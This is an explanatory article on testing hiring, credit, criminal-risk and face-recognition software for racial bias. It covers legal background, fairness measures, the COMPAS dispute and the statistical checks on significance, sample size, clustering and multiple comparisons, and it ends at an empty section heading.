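# Testing AI decision systems for racial bias and reporting what is found

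## What it means to test a decision system for racial bias

Employers, lenders, hospitals and police forces use software to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, extra medical care or a visit from a detective. Testing that software for racial bias means systematically comparing its results for people of different racial and ethnic groups. The field's statistical methods come from the social sciences and much of its vocabulary comes from American civil rights law, which is why so many of its leading cases are American.

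A *decision system* is software whose score, ranking, match or recommendation affects what happens to a person, whether or not a human approves the final decision. An *audit* is a planned test of such a system against a stated standard, and the *evaluator* is whoever carries it out.

Suppose a company advertises for a warehouse supervisor and a thousand people apply. A screening tool scores each application and sends those above a certain score to a recruiter, who never opens the rest. The tool's maker built it by training a program on several years of the company's old applications, and what became of each applicant, to find which features went with a good result. The application form does not ask about race, and the tool was never given that information.

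### How race gets into a tool that never sees it

A hiring tool's bias may come from the old applications it learned from. If the company's recruiters used to pass over Black applicants, the tool has learned to do the same. *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), from the California Civil Rights Council, describes a hiring tool that rejects women because it mimics a mostly male workforce. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts Jeffrey Dastin's 2018 report that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". A tool could learn to mark down résumés that name a Black professional association in the same way. Even if the recruiters were not prejudiced, the tool's scores for Black applicants may be less accurate if the old files contain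 few of them to learn from.

Bias can also enter through the outcome that the tool predicts. A computer can't look up whether someone is "a good employee", so the maker has to pick a stand-in, such as whether the company hired the person or what rating a supervisor later gave. Suppose supervisors rated Black employees lower for the same work. A tool that predicted those ratings perfectly would reproduce the supervisors' bias, and checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem, because accuracy is measured against those same ratings. This is called *label bias*, and it is probably the hardest of these problems to see from outside.

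Deleting every input that mentions race, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness", fails because other inputs carry the same information, as Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. In a segregated city, a postcode is a good indicator of race, and a first name or a school may be too. Such inputs are called *proxies*. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model that raises a lender's overall profits while refusing creditworthy minority applicants, because the data still reflect the effects of redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

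Deleting the proxies as well is hard because the same input can be both a proxy and a real qualification. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that traces each hiring decision to the factors behind it and corrects for those that produce a gap between groups. The correction narrowed the gap substantially but did not close it, because the merit features were correlated with the protected traits.

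The last way bias can enter is through the *threshold*, the score an applicant needs to pass. Suppose that Black and white applicants' scores both follow a bell curve of the same width, but the Black average is 0.3 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). If the company sets the threshold one standard deviation below the white average, 84% of white applicants and 76% of Black applicants pass, so the Black pass rate is about nine-tenths of the white rate. If it sets the threshold one standard deviation above the white average, 16% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants pass, and the ratio falls to about six-tenths. A recruiter who raises the threshold because there are fewer interview slots can therefore make the relative gap much wider without any change to the tool or the scores.

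Having a recruiter at the end of the process does not guarantee protection against any of this. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) treat human bias as a separate source, alongside the systemic bias of institutions and the statistical bias of data and models. They warn against assuming that human control will fix the other two.

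### Disparity, disparate treatment and disparate impact

If the tool passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the gap is a *disparity*. A disparity is a measured difference between racial groups in outcomes or errors, whatever its cause and whether or not it is fair.

*Disparate treatment* means deciding differently because of a person's race, for example if the tool gives the same application a lower score when the name suggests a Black applicant. *Disparate impact* concerns a rule that does not mention race but burdens one racial group more than another. American employment guidance also calls this "adverse impact".

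The second idea became part of American law through a lawsuit over Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina, which had 95 employees when the suit began, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company hired Black workers only into its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other operating department. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment section of the Civil Rights Act (Title VII) took effect, the company began requiring new employees who wanted to work outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. It set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates. Neither test measured the ability to do a particular job. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their work satisfactorily.

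An appeals court found no racial purpose behind the requirements and let them stand. The Supreme Court reversed in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), holding that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. The legal question is nearly the same when an employer uses a screening tool instead of aptitude tests.

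A disparity does not by itself settle whether a system is unfair. The gap may be noise. Ferrara found that standard measures often raise false alarms in small groups, especially *intersectional* ones, which are defined by several attributes at once (Black women aged 18 to 29, for instance), while rigid cut-offs miss substantial gaps in large groups. The gap may also follow from something the job requires. If fewer Black applicants in the pool hold a forklift licence, and the supervisor must drive a forklift, the tool may be responding only to the licence. This defence calls for a little caution, because a requirement can seem reasonable without being necessary for the job, as a high school diploma presumably did in 1965.

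The gap may also have arisen before the tool evaluated anyone. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most of the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were nonwhite, and most of the staff in its other jobs were white. The Supreme Court did not accept this difference as proof of discrimination and required the workers to identify the specific practice that caused it.

Equal pass rates don't prove that a model is unbiased, either. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel in the totals while individuals still face different rules. US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule as a rough guide to which gaps in pass rates call for scrutiny, but no such threshold can show whether equal rates hide offsetting biases.

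How much a disparity should count in law is now disputed. A Title VII claim of disparate impact has three steps. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's guidelines were unconstitutional. In the Office's view, employers should be liable only where the effects of a practice strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and selection tests are presumed to be job-related. The Office argued that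 the threat of lawsuits based on statistics alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cited New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters had done better than others on a promotion exam. The fire department could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or throw them out because of the racial gap and deny promotions to people who had earned them.

That worry has some force, and so does the reasoning in *Griggs* that a requirement unrelated to the job excludes people whatever its author intended. The older law stands for now. The law firm Crowell told employers in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that they can still face liability, because the opinion does not have the force of law. The guidelines may not last, however. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone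 to the White House for review. If courts adopt the Justice Department's view, a comparison of pass rates alone will count for less in a lawsuit, and evidence that isolates what the tool contributed will count for more.

Race is a social category whose boundaries vary between countries and over time. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, language or national origin, ancestry to where a person's ancestors came from, and skin tone to a physical trait that can be measured with an instrument. These categories overlap but are not the same. Schwartz and colleagues note that people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones, which people in other groups share, so skin tone is a poor substitute for race.

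### From paired testers to software audits

People tested for discrimination long before software made decisions. Fair-housing groups in the United States sent a Black tester and a white tester, with matching incomes and stories, to ask the same landlord about the same flat, then compared what each was told. In 1977 the federal housing department ran such tests in 40 metropolitan areas. Researchers did the same with employers, at first in person and then by post. In Britain in 1970, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke published one of the first studies to use matched written applications.

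Paired testing is used to detect disparate treatment, and its strength is that the two testers differ in only one relevant respect. The *Griggs* decision encouraged comparisons of how whole groups fare under a rule, which are used to detect disparate impact. Software audits adopted both methods.

Bias audits of automated decision systems began to appear in the mid-2010s. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, traces such work in employment back to Datta and colleagues, who found in 2015 that women saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs than men did. In 2018 the Gender Shades study compared how well commercial face-analysis products worked on lighter and darker faces. Imana and colleagues showed in 2021 that an advertising platform's optimisation can skew who sees a job advertisement by gender, whatever audience the advertiser chose. Much of this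 early work on job advertising measured gaps between men and women. The same methods can be used to test for racial bias, but evaluators often do not know anyone's race, which complicates the testing considerably.

### Where the test cases come from

To test the screening tool, an evaluator needs either cases to run through it or records of cases it has already processed. These can come from three sources, and the choice of source largely determines what the audit can find.

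A *reference dataset* is a fixed collection of test cases with documented origin and labels, which evaluators reuse to compare systems. They can use it to check whether a system makes more mistakes on one group than on another, and whether a rival product does better on the same cases. They need a way to run the whole collection through the system, and they need trustworthy answers for the cases, such as which two photographs show the same person. This approach works well for face recognition but much less well for hiring, because jobs differ and few employers could provide real applications along with each person's race and later performance.

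When no suitable collection of cases exists, evaluators collect or write their own to make a *self-built test*. The best-known kind is the *matched-pair test*, which comes directly from the housing tests that sent two testers to the same landlord. The evaluator submits the same application twice, changing only a signal of race such as the name. This works well for the narrow question of whether that signal changes the decision. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* recommends keeping the design of the old employer studies but testing the algorithm instead of the employer.

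Such tests require only the ability to submit applications and see the results, so they can be very large. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as recruiters, giving each more than 24,000 paired postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, but the gap reversed in later generations. An evaluator therefore cannot assume which group a tool will disfavour, or that last year's result holds for this year's model. But because the applications are invented and matched in pairs, these tests cannot show how many of a company's real applicants a threshold or a diploma requirement turns away.

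A *records audit* analyzes decisions that the system made about real people. It shows what happened to the applicants, which is probably what they would want to know. It also requires the most access. The evaluator needs the tool's scores, the decisions that followed, and each person's race or an estimate of it. Ideally, the evaluator also has some measure of how the people hired turned out, though this is missing for everyone the company rejected.

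Companies seldom volunteer such files, so laws on keeping and reporting data matter a good deal. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years. But at the federal level, the EEOC has proposed to revoke the requirement that employers report the race and sex of their workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

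Records also combine the tool's effect with the effects of the rest of the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* distinguishes testing how a hiring tool behaves from testing the results of the whole process. Our warehouse company might have a tool that treats matched applications identically and a recruiter who interviews mostly white people from the list it produces. A matched-pair test of the tool would miss the recruiter's effect, while an audit of final hires would find the racial gap but could lead auditors to attribute it to the tool.

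### Who does the testing

The maker of the tool is best placed to test it. It holds the training data, knows what outcome the tool predicts, can rerun the system repeatedly, and can fix a fault before it affects any applicant. But it also chooses the test and can withhold the result. Makers left to themselves have an uneven record. In 2020, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the practices and public claims of 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments and found that the vendors varied widely in how they validated their products and how much attention they paid to adverse impact.

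A hired firm has some independence from its client, which some laws now require. New York City, for example, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The firm can see confidential records under contract, but the client pays it and often decides which records it sees.

Outsiders such as academics and journalists have no obligations to the maker and can publish what they find, but their access is limited. They can usually send in test cases, and sometimes they obtain records, but they rarely see how the system arrives at a score. They may therefore be able to show that a gap exists but not which input produced it. A rejected applicant has even less information, with only one decision to look at and nothing to compare it with. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* points out that even a full set of group pass rates would not help the applicant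 much, because someone contesting a rejection needs to know which factors counted in that case.

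## Measuring a disparity and judging whether it is real

Suppose 250 people apply to the warehouse company in one month, 200 of them white and 50 Black. The screening tool passes 100 of the white applicants and 19 of the Black applicants. Suppose the company then hires all 250 for a trial period and records who is good at the job. Almost no real employer would do this, but it lets us compute the usual measures from the same eight numbers.

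| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, good at the job | 80 | 15 |
| Passed, not good at the job | 20 | 4 |
| Rejected, good at the job | 40 | 15 |
| Rejected, not good at the job | 60 | 16 |

### The measures and the harms they catch

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. In this example, it is 50% for white applicants and 38% for Black applicants. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Both measures detect exclusion, where a group gets interviews or loans at a lower rate, whatever the reason. They are common in hiring because an evaluator can compute them without knowing who was good at the job.

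The *false negative rate* is the share of people who deserved a yes but got a no. The tool rejected 40 of the 120 good white workers (33%) and 15 of the 30 good Black workers (50%). This measure reflects the harm of turning away qualified people. Some evaluators instead report the *true positive rate* (TPR), which is 100% minus the false negative rate. Computer scientists call equal TPRs across all groups "equal opportunity." Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, measure departures from equal opportunity by the largest TPR gap between any two groups.

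The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people meriting a no who got a yes, here 20 of 80 white applicants (25%) and 4 of 20 Black applicants (20%). In hiring, a false positive mostly harms the employer. But "positive" only means that the software detected what it was built to detect, and in other settings that is bad for the person. If a positive means a high risk of crime or a match with a suspect's face, the false positives are innocent people, and the FPR measures the harm to them.

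*Predictive value* measures how often a given decision proves right. Of the applicants who passed, 80 of 100 white workers and 15 of 19 Black workers were good at the job, so the *positive predictive value* (PPV) is 80% for white applicants and 79% for Black applicants. A large gap would mean that passing was a less reliable sign of good performance for one group, or that one group had to meet a higher standard to pass. Rejections can be checked the same way. Among those rejected, 40% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants would have done the job well.

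*Calibration* applies the same idea to the scores. Suppose each score is an estimated probability of doing well. The scores are calibrated within groups if about 70% of applicants with a score of 70% do well among both Black and white applicants, and likewise for every other score. If 85% of the Black applicants with a score of 70% did well, the tool would be underrating them. Calibrated scores can still produce unequal predictive values, because one group's passing applicants may score further above the threshold than another's.

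In this example the predictive values are almost identical, yet the tool rejects half of the good Black workers and a third of the good white ones. An evaluator who reported only predictive value would miss this disparity.

### The COMPAS dispute

The choice between these measures became a public argument in 2016, over a tool called COMPAS that Northpointe, its maker, sold to American courts and prisons. COMPAS scored defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime, and judges could consult the scores. It did not use race as an input.

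For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Among defendants with no new charges, 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) had received such a score, compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Researchers have since used the data heavily as a benchmark, despite flaws in how ProPublica assembled it.

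William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied for Northpointe that summer, in *COMPAS Risk Scales*, that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge sees a score without knowing who will reoffend, and needs to know how far to trust it. By that standard the tool looked even-handed. In ProPublica's own counts, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a score of 5 or more went on to reoffend.

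Both sides had their arithmetic right. Alexandra Chouldechova explained how that could be in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let *p* be the *base rate*, the share of a group that in fact reoffends. The share of the group that the tool flags correctly is *p* × TPR, and the share that it flags wrongly is (1 − *p*) × FPR. Predictive value is the first of these divided by their sum, and rearranging gives:

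FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and both measures are 70%. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 350 of them, and because those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, it also flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 13%. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

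Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who do not reoffend have the same average score *x* in both groups, and people who do reoffend have the same average score *y* in both groups. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which means that (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If the base rates differ, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this equation for both groups only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly. Otherwise, at least one of the conditions fails.

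These proofs are a weaker defence of COMPAS than people sometimes take them to be, because they do not show that the gap in false positive rates had to be as large as it was. COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants (72%) than for white defendants (52%), which pushed the false positive rate for Black defendants up further. If their true positive rate had also been 52%, and everything else in the formula had stayed the same, their false positive rate would have been about 33% instead of 45%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for roughly 9 points of the gap, and the other 12 or so come from how much more readily the tool flagged Black defendants, whether or not they went on to reoffend. This division is rough, since moving the threshold would change the predictive value too, but it shows that the proofs left room for dispute.

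The proofs also don't show that the base rates were right. The data record new charges, and a person can commit a crime without facing charges. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, that is another case of label bias, and both the base rate for Black defendants and the predictive value that Northpointe relied on are too high.

The formula also applies to human decisions, such as those of a judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe by instinct. When base rates are equal, it doesn't justify unequal error rates. In the warehouse example, 60% of each group was good at the job, so equal error rates were mathematically possible, and the higher false negative rate for Black applicants needs another explanation.

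### Choosing between the measures

Comparing error rates matters because it shows who bears a system's mistakes. A defendant who was never going to reoffend does not deserve a high score, and it seems unjust for that person's chance of getting one to depend on race. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who named the standard of equal opportunity in 2016, also proposed a stricter one, "equalized odds", under which both the true and the false positive rates match across groups.

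A group's error rates depend on how risk is spread within the group as well as on how the tool treats its members. Suppose a tool knows everybody's exact risk of reoffending and flags people above 50%. In one group, 80 people have a 60% risk and 20 have a 20% risk. In the other, 20 people have a 60% risk and 80 have a 20% risk. On average, the tool wrongly flags 32 of the 48 people in the first group who do not reoffend, and 8 of the 72 in the second. The false positive rates are 67% and 11%, although every score is accurate and the threshold is the same for everyone. Brian Hedden used a similar example, with people who carry weighted coins, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He concluded that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups is plausibly a requirement of fairness.

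Even a tool that estimated everyone's risk exactly could have unequal error rates across racial groups, which is a good argument against treating such rates as proof of unfairness. The argument is less useful for judging a real tool, because no real tool estimates risk exactly and a bad one can easily be calibrated. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel gave the example of a lender who scores applicants only by neighbourhood. If white and minority applicants within each neighbourhood default at about the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race. But because the lender ignores income, the scores also shut out creditworthy people in poorer neighbourhoods, as redlining did.

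Selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so they can be used when outcome data is untrustworthy. That matters a lot when the only available label is a supervisor's rating or an arrest. But selection rates also ignore merit. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object that a system's maker can improve its figures on such a measure by knowingly making wrong predictions, for instance by passing unqualified people from the group with the lower rate.

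The sensible choice of measure depends on the harm an error could cause. For a face match that can lead to an arrest, the false positive rate matters most. For a program that offers extra medical care, the worst mistake is to miss a sick patient, so the false negative rate matters more. In hiring, nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so evaluators usually compare selection rates instead. Where outcomes are known, it is probably best to publish the four counts for each group, as in the table above, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

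### The four-fifths rule

To judge an impact ratio of 0.76, an evaluator needs a standard for how low is too low. The usual one in the United States comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, and the departments of Labor and Justice issued the guidelines together in August 1978, according to EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*.

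The *four-fifths rule*, as worded in EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), is less strict than its reputation suggests. Agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally won't regard a higher rate that way. But a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at a longer period or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere. If an employer kept no records and has too few workers from the group, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing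 data.

The Guidelines also direct agencies to look first at the whole selection process and normally not to examine its individual steps if the final result shows no adverse impact. This could exempt a screening tool that has an adverse impact, because the tool is only one step of several. The Supreme Court narrowed the exemption in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), holding that a balanced final result is no defence for a test that screened out Black candidates at an earlier step.

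The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports a 2–1 vote to do so on 8 December, though other outlets have yet to confirm it. The EEOC's summary of the plan says rescission would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The Labor Department's copy was still in the federal code in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. Evaluators will presumably keep computing the ratio either way, since it is simple and well known in the field.

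The four-fifths rule is simple, but it ignores sample size. In the warehouse example, one more successful Black applicant would have made the pass rate 20 of 50 and raised the ratio to exactly 0.80, which meets the threshold. With groups of this size, a tool with a true pass rate of 50% for both groups would still produce a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants about one time in ten.

### Testing whether the gap could be chance

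The standard check is the *pooled two-proportion z-test*. It starts by assuming that the two groups have the same true selection rate and works out how surprising the observed gap would be. Write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the numbers of applicants, and *p̂* for the selection rate of both groups together. Then:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

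The bottom of the fraction is the *standard error*, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. If *z* is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time, and by convention evaluators call the gap statistically significant.

In the warehouse example, 119 of 250 applicants passed, so *p̂* is 0.476. The standard error is 0.079, the gap is 0.12, and *z* is about 1.5. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time. So the ratio fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

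If the company collected ten times as much data and the rates stayed the same, 1,000 of 2,000 white applicants and 190 of 500 Black applicants would pass. The ratio would still be 0.76, but *z* would rise to about 4.8, and chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

A gap can also be statistically significant but pass the four-fifths rule. If 50% of 10,000 white applicants and 48% of 10,000 Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.96, well above the 0.8 threshold, but *z* is about 2.8, so the gap is small but almost certainly real. With enough data, almost any requirement will produce a significant difference between some pair of groups. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a related complaint that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on one protected group or another. Significance shows that a gap probably exists. Whether a two-point gap matters, which here means 200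 fewer Black applicants passing, is a separate judgement.

Many evaluators therefore require both a low ratio and statistical significance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts a job as showing adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96. Requiring both protects an employer from failing because of chance results in a single month, but it also means that a small employer will almost never fail, however biased its tool is.

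A *confidence interval* gives more information than either condition. It is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, usually at the 95% level. For the original 250 applicants, the interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.52 to 1.11, so the data fit both a tool that passes Black applicants at half the white rate and one that slightly favours Black applicants. With ten times the data, the interval shrinks to between 0.67 and 0.86. Even with a *z* of 4.8, which leaves almost no doubt that a gap exists, the evaluator cannot be sure that the true ratio is below 0.8. The *z*-test compares the gap with zero, and the four-fifths rule compares the ratio with 0.8, so the result of one is a poor guide to the result of the other.

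### How large a sample a gap requires

A gap that is not statistically significant is not evidence that the groups fare equally. If the true pass rates were 50% for white applicants and 38% for Black applicants, an audit of 200 white and 50 Black applicants would detect the difference only about one time in three. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how small a gap the audit needs to detect, then calculate the sample size that requires.

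The usual target is to detect a real gap 80% of the time, using the 5% standard of significance. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates, each group then needs roughly this many people:

*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from adding 1.96, for the 5% standard, and 0.84, for the 80% target, then squaring the sum. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people required.

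| True rates in the two groups | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | 3,200 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 0.80 | 35,000 |
| 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 9,800 |

The first three rows have the same impact ratio, but the required sample grows about ninetyfold as the selection rate falls from 50% to 1%. A company that hires one applicant in a hundred may never have enough applicants to test its final decisions properly.

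The size of the smaller group limits how small a disparity an evaluator can reliably detect. With 50 Black applicants and an unlimited number of white applicants, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap were at least about 19 percentage points. After a certain point, money spent on more data from the larger group is mostly wasted.

Error rates need even larger samples, because each one is calculated from only some of the people. In the warehouse example, the false negative rate for Black applicants is based on only the 30 who were good at the job. The *z* statistic is only 1.7, even though the gap between 50% and 33% looks alarming.

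Very rare errors need a different approach, because a test may not find any. If an evaluator runs *n* independent tests and sees no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. A face matcher that makes no mistakes in 300 comparisons might therefore be wrong once in a hundred times, which would produce tens of thousands of errors in a search through millions of photographs.

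### Repeated tests of the same people

These formulas assume that cases are independent, but cases often aren't. Suppose an evaluator tests a face matcher on 1,000 photographs of Black people, made up of 20 photographs each of 50 people. If the software does poorly on one person's face, it will probably do poorly on most of that person's photographs, so the test gives the evaluator rather little information about anyone besides those 50 people.

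Statisticians correct for repeated cases from the same person by computing an *effective sample size*, *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], where *n* is the total number of cases, *m* is the number per person, and ρ measures how alike the results for one person are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 photographs of each person and a ρ of 0.5, 1,000 photographs provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. An evaluator who used 1,000 as the sample size in the *z*-test would get a *z* more than three times too large.

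Pairs of photographs can mislead even more. Fifty people yield 1,225 different pairs, but each person appears in 49 of them, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

The problem also comes up in hiring. The vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied keeps an applicant's results on its assessment games and reuses them for any job the person applies to within 330 days, so two rejections based on the same results are not independent. The simplest remedy is to keep one case per person. Another is the *cluster bootstrap*, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws a random sample of people, with all of each person's cases, and sees how much the measured gap varies between samples.

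### False alarms from many comparisons

At a 5% significance level, a fair tool will fail about one test in twenty. If an evaluator compares Black and white pass rates for 20 jobs, none of which has a real gap, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant result. An audit that splits its results by job, region and year can easily involve hundreds of comparisons.

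The oldest way to limit false alarms from running many tests is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap counts only if its *p*-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large) is at most 0.0025, rather than 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it also misses many real gaps.

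The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* allows some false alarms but limits their average share of the results that the evaluator flags, usually to 5%. The evaluator lists the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/*m*, the second with 0.05 × 2/*m*, and so on, where *m* is the number of tests. The last *p*-value at or below its limit counts as significant, and so do all the ones before it.

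Suppose ten jobs give *p*-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.041, 0.09, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80. Without correction, five jobs look biased. Bonferroni sets the limit at 0.005 and leaves two. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four, because the fourth value, 0.018, is within its limit of 0.020, while the fifth, 0.041, exceeds its limit of 0.025 and all later values exceed theirs.

Correcting for multiple tests can change a finding substantially. Bommasani and colleagues tested hundreds of jobs separately and at first found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of them and against Hispanic applicants in 6.1%. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the figures fell to 10.6% and 0.8%. The correction removed most of the apparent evidence of adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, but evidence of adverse impact against Black applicants remained.

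The right correction depends on how the result will be used. An evaluator who plans to accuse one employer publicly should probably use something as strict as Bonferroni. One who is listing jobs for closer inspection can tolerate a few false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for legal enforcement, because the EEOC can investigate any single employer whose jobs show adverse impact. The evaluator has to choose the correction before looking at the data and count every comparison, including those left out of the final report.

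### Groups that become too small

A tool can treat Black applicants fairly on average, and women fairly on average, and still treat Black women badly. Testing every intersectional group could reveal this, but the groups shrink quickly. If the 50 Black applicants are split by sex and four age bands, each group has about six people on average. With *n* two-way attributes there are 2ⁿ groups. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three two-way attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups.

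Small groups also distort any measure based on the widest gap. Suppose a tool has a true positive rate of 70% for every group, and an evaluator measures it in groups that each contain 50 qualified people. Chance alone will produce an average gap of about 7 points between two groups, and about 24 points between the highest and lowest of 20 groups. The impact ratio has the same weakness because it compares each group with whichever one happened to do best. Bommasani and colleagues leave out any job with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race, which reduces the noise but leaves those jobs unchecked.

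Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, that looking only at the widest gap ignores every group in between. In their experiments on US Census data, the groups with the most favourable outcomes in the data also tended to have the highest true positive rates in the models' predictions, even when the models were trained with fairness constraints. The widest gap alone would not reveal that pattern, so they recommend checking whether a model reproduces the ranking of groups found in the data.

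Michael Kearns and colleagues propose another method, which multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population so that noisy results from tiny groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people an audit should protect. If the permitted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since a model that was wrong about every member would pass. The method also rewards makers for having little data on a group. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If that group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the maker collects more data until the group makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, although the model is no worse.

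Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of performance for every group and stating openly who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the minimum is 70% accuracy. An "optimist" presumes that the tool is fair and rejects it only if some group's accuracy is clearly below 70%. A "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and accepts it only if every group's accuracy is clearly above 70%. In a group of 1,000 people, the optimist would reject the tool if its measured accuracy were below 67%. In a group of 50, by the same formula, the optimist would accept anything above about 58%, while the pessimist would require about 80%. For results in between, the data are inconclusive, and the verdict depends on whether the maker has to prove that the tool works for that group or the group has to prove that it does not.

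## Finding out the race of the people in the data

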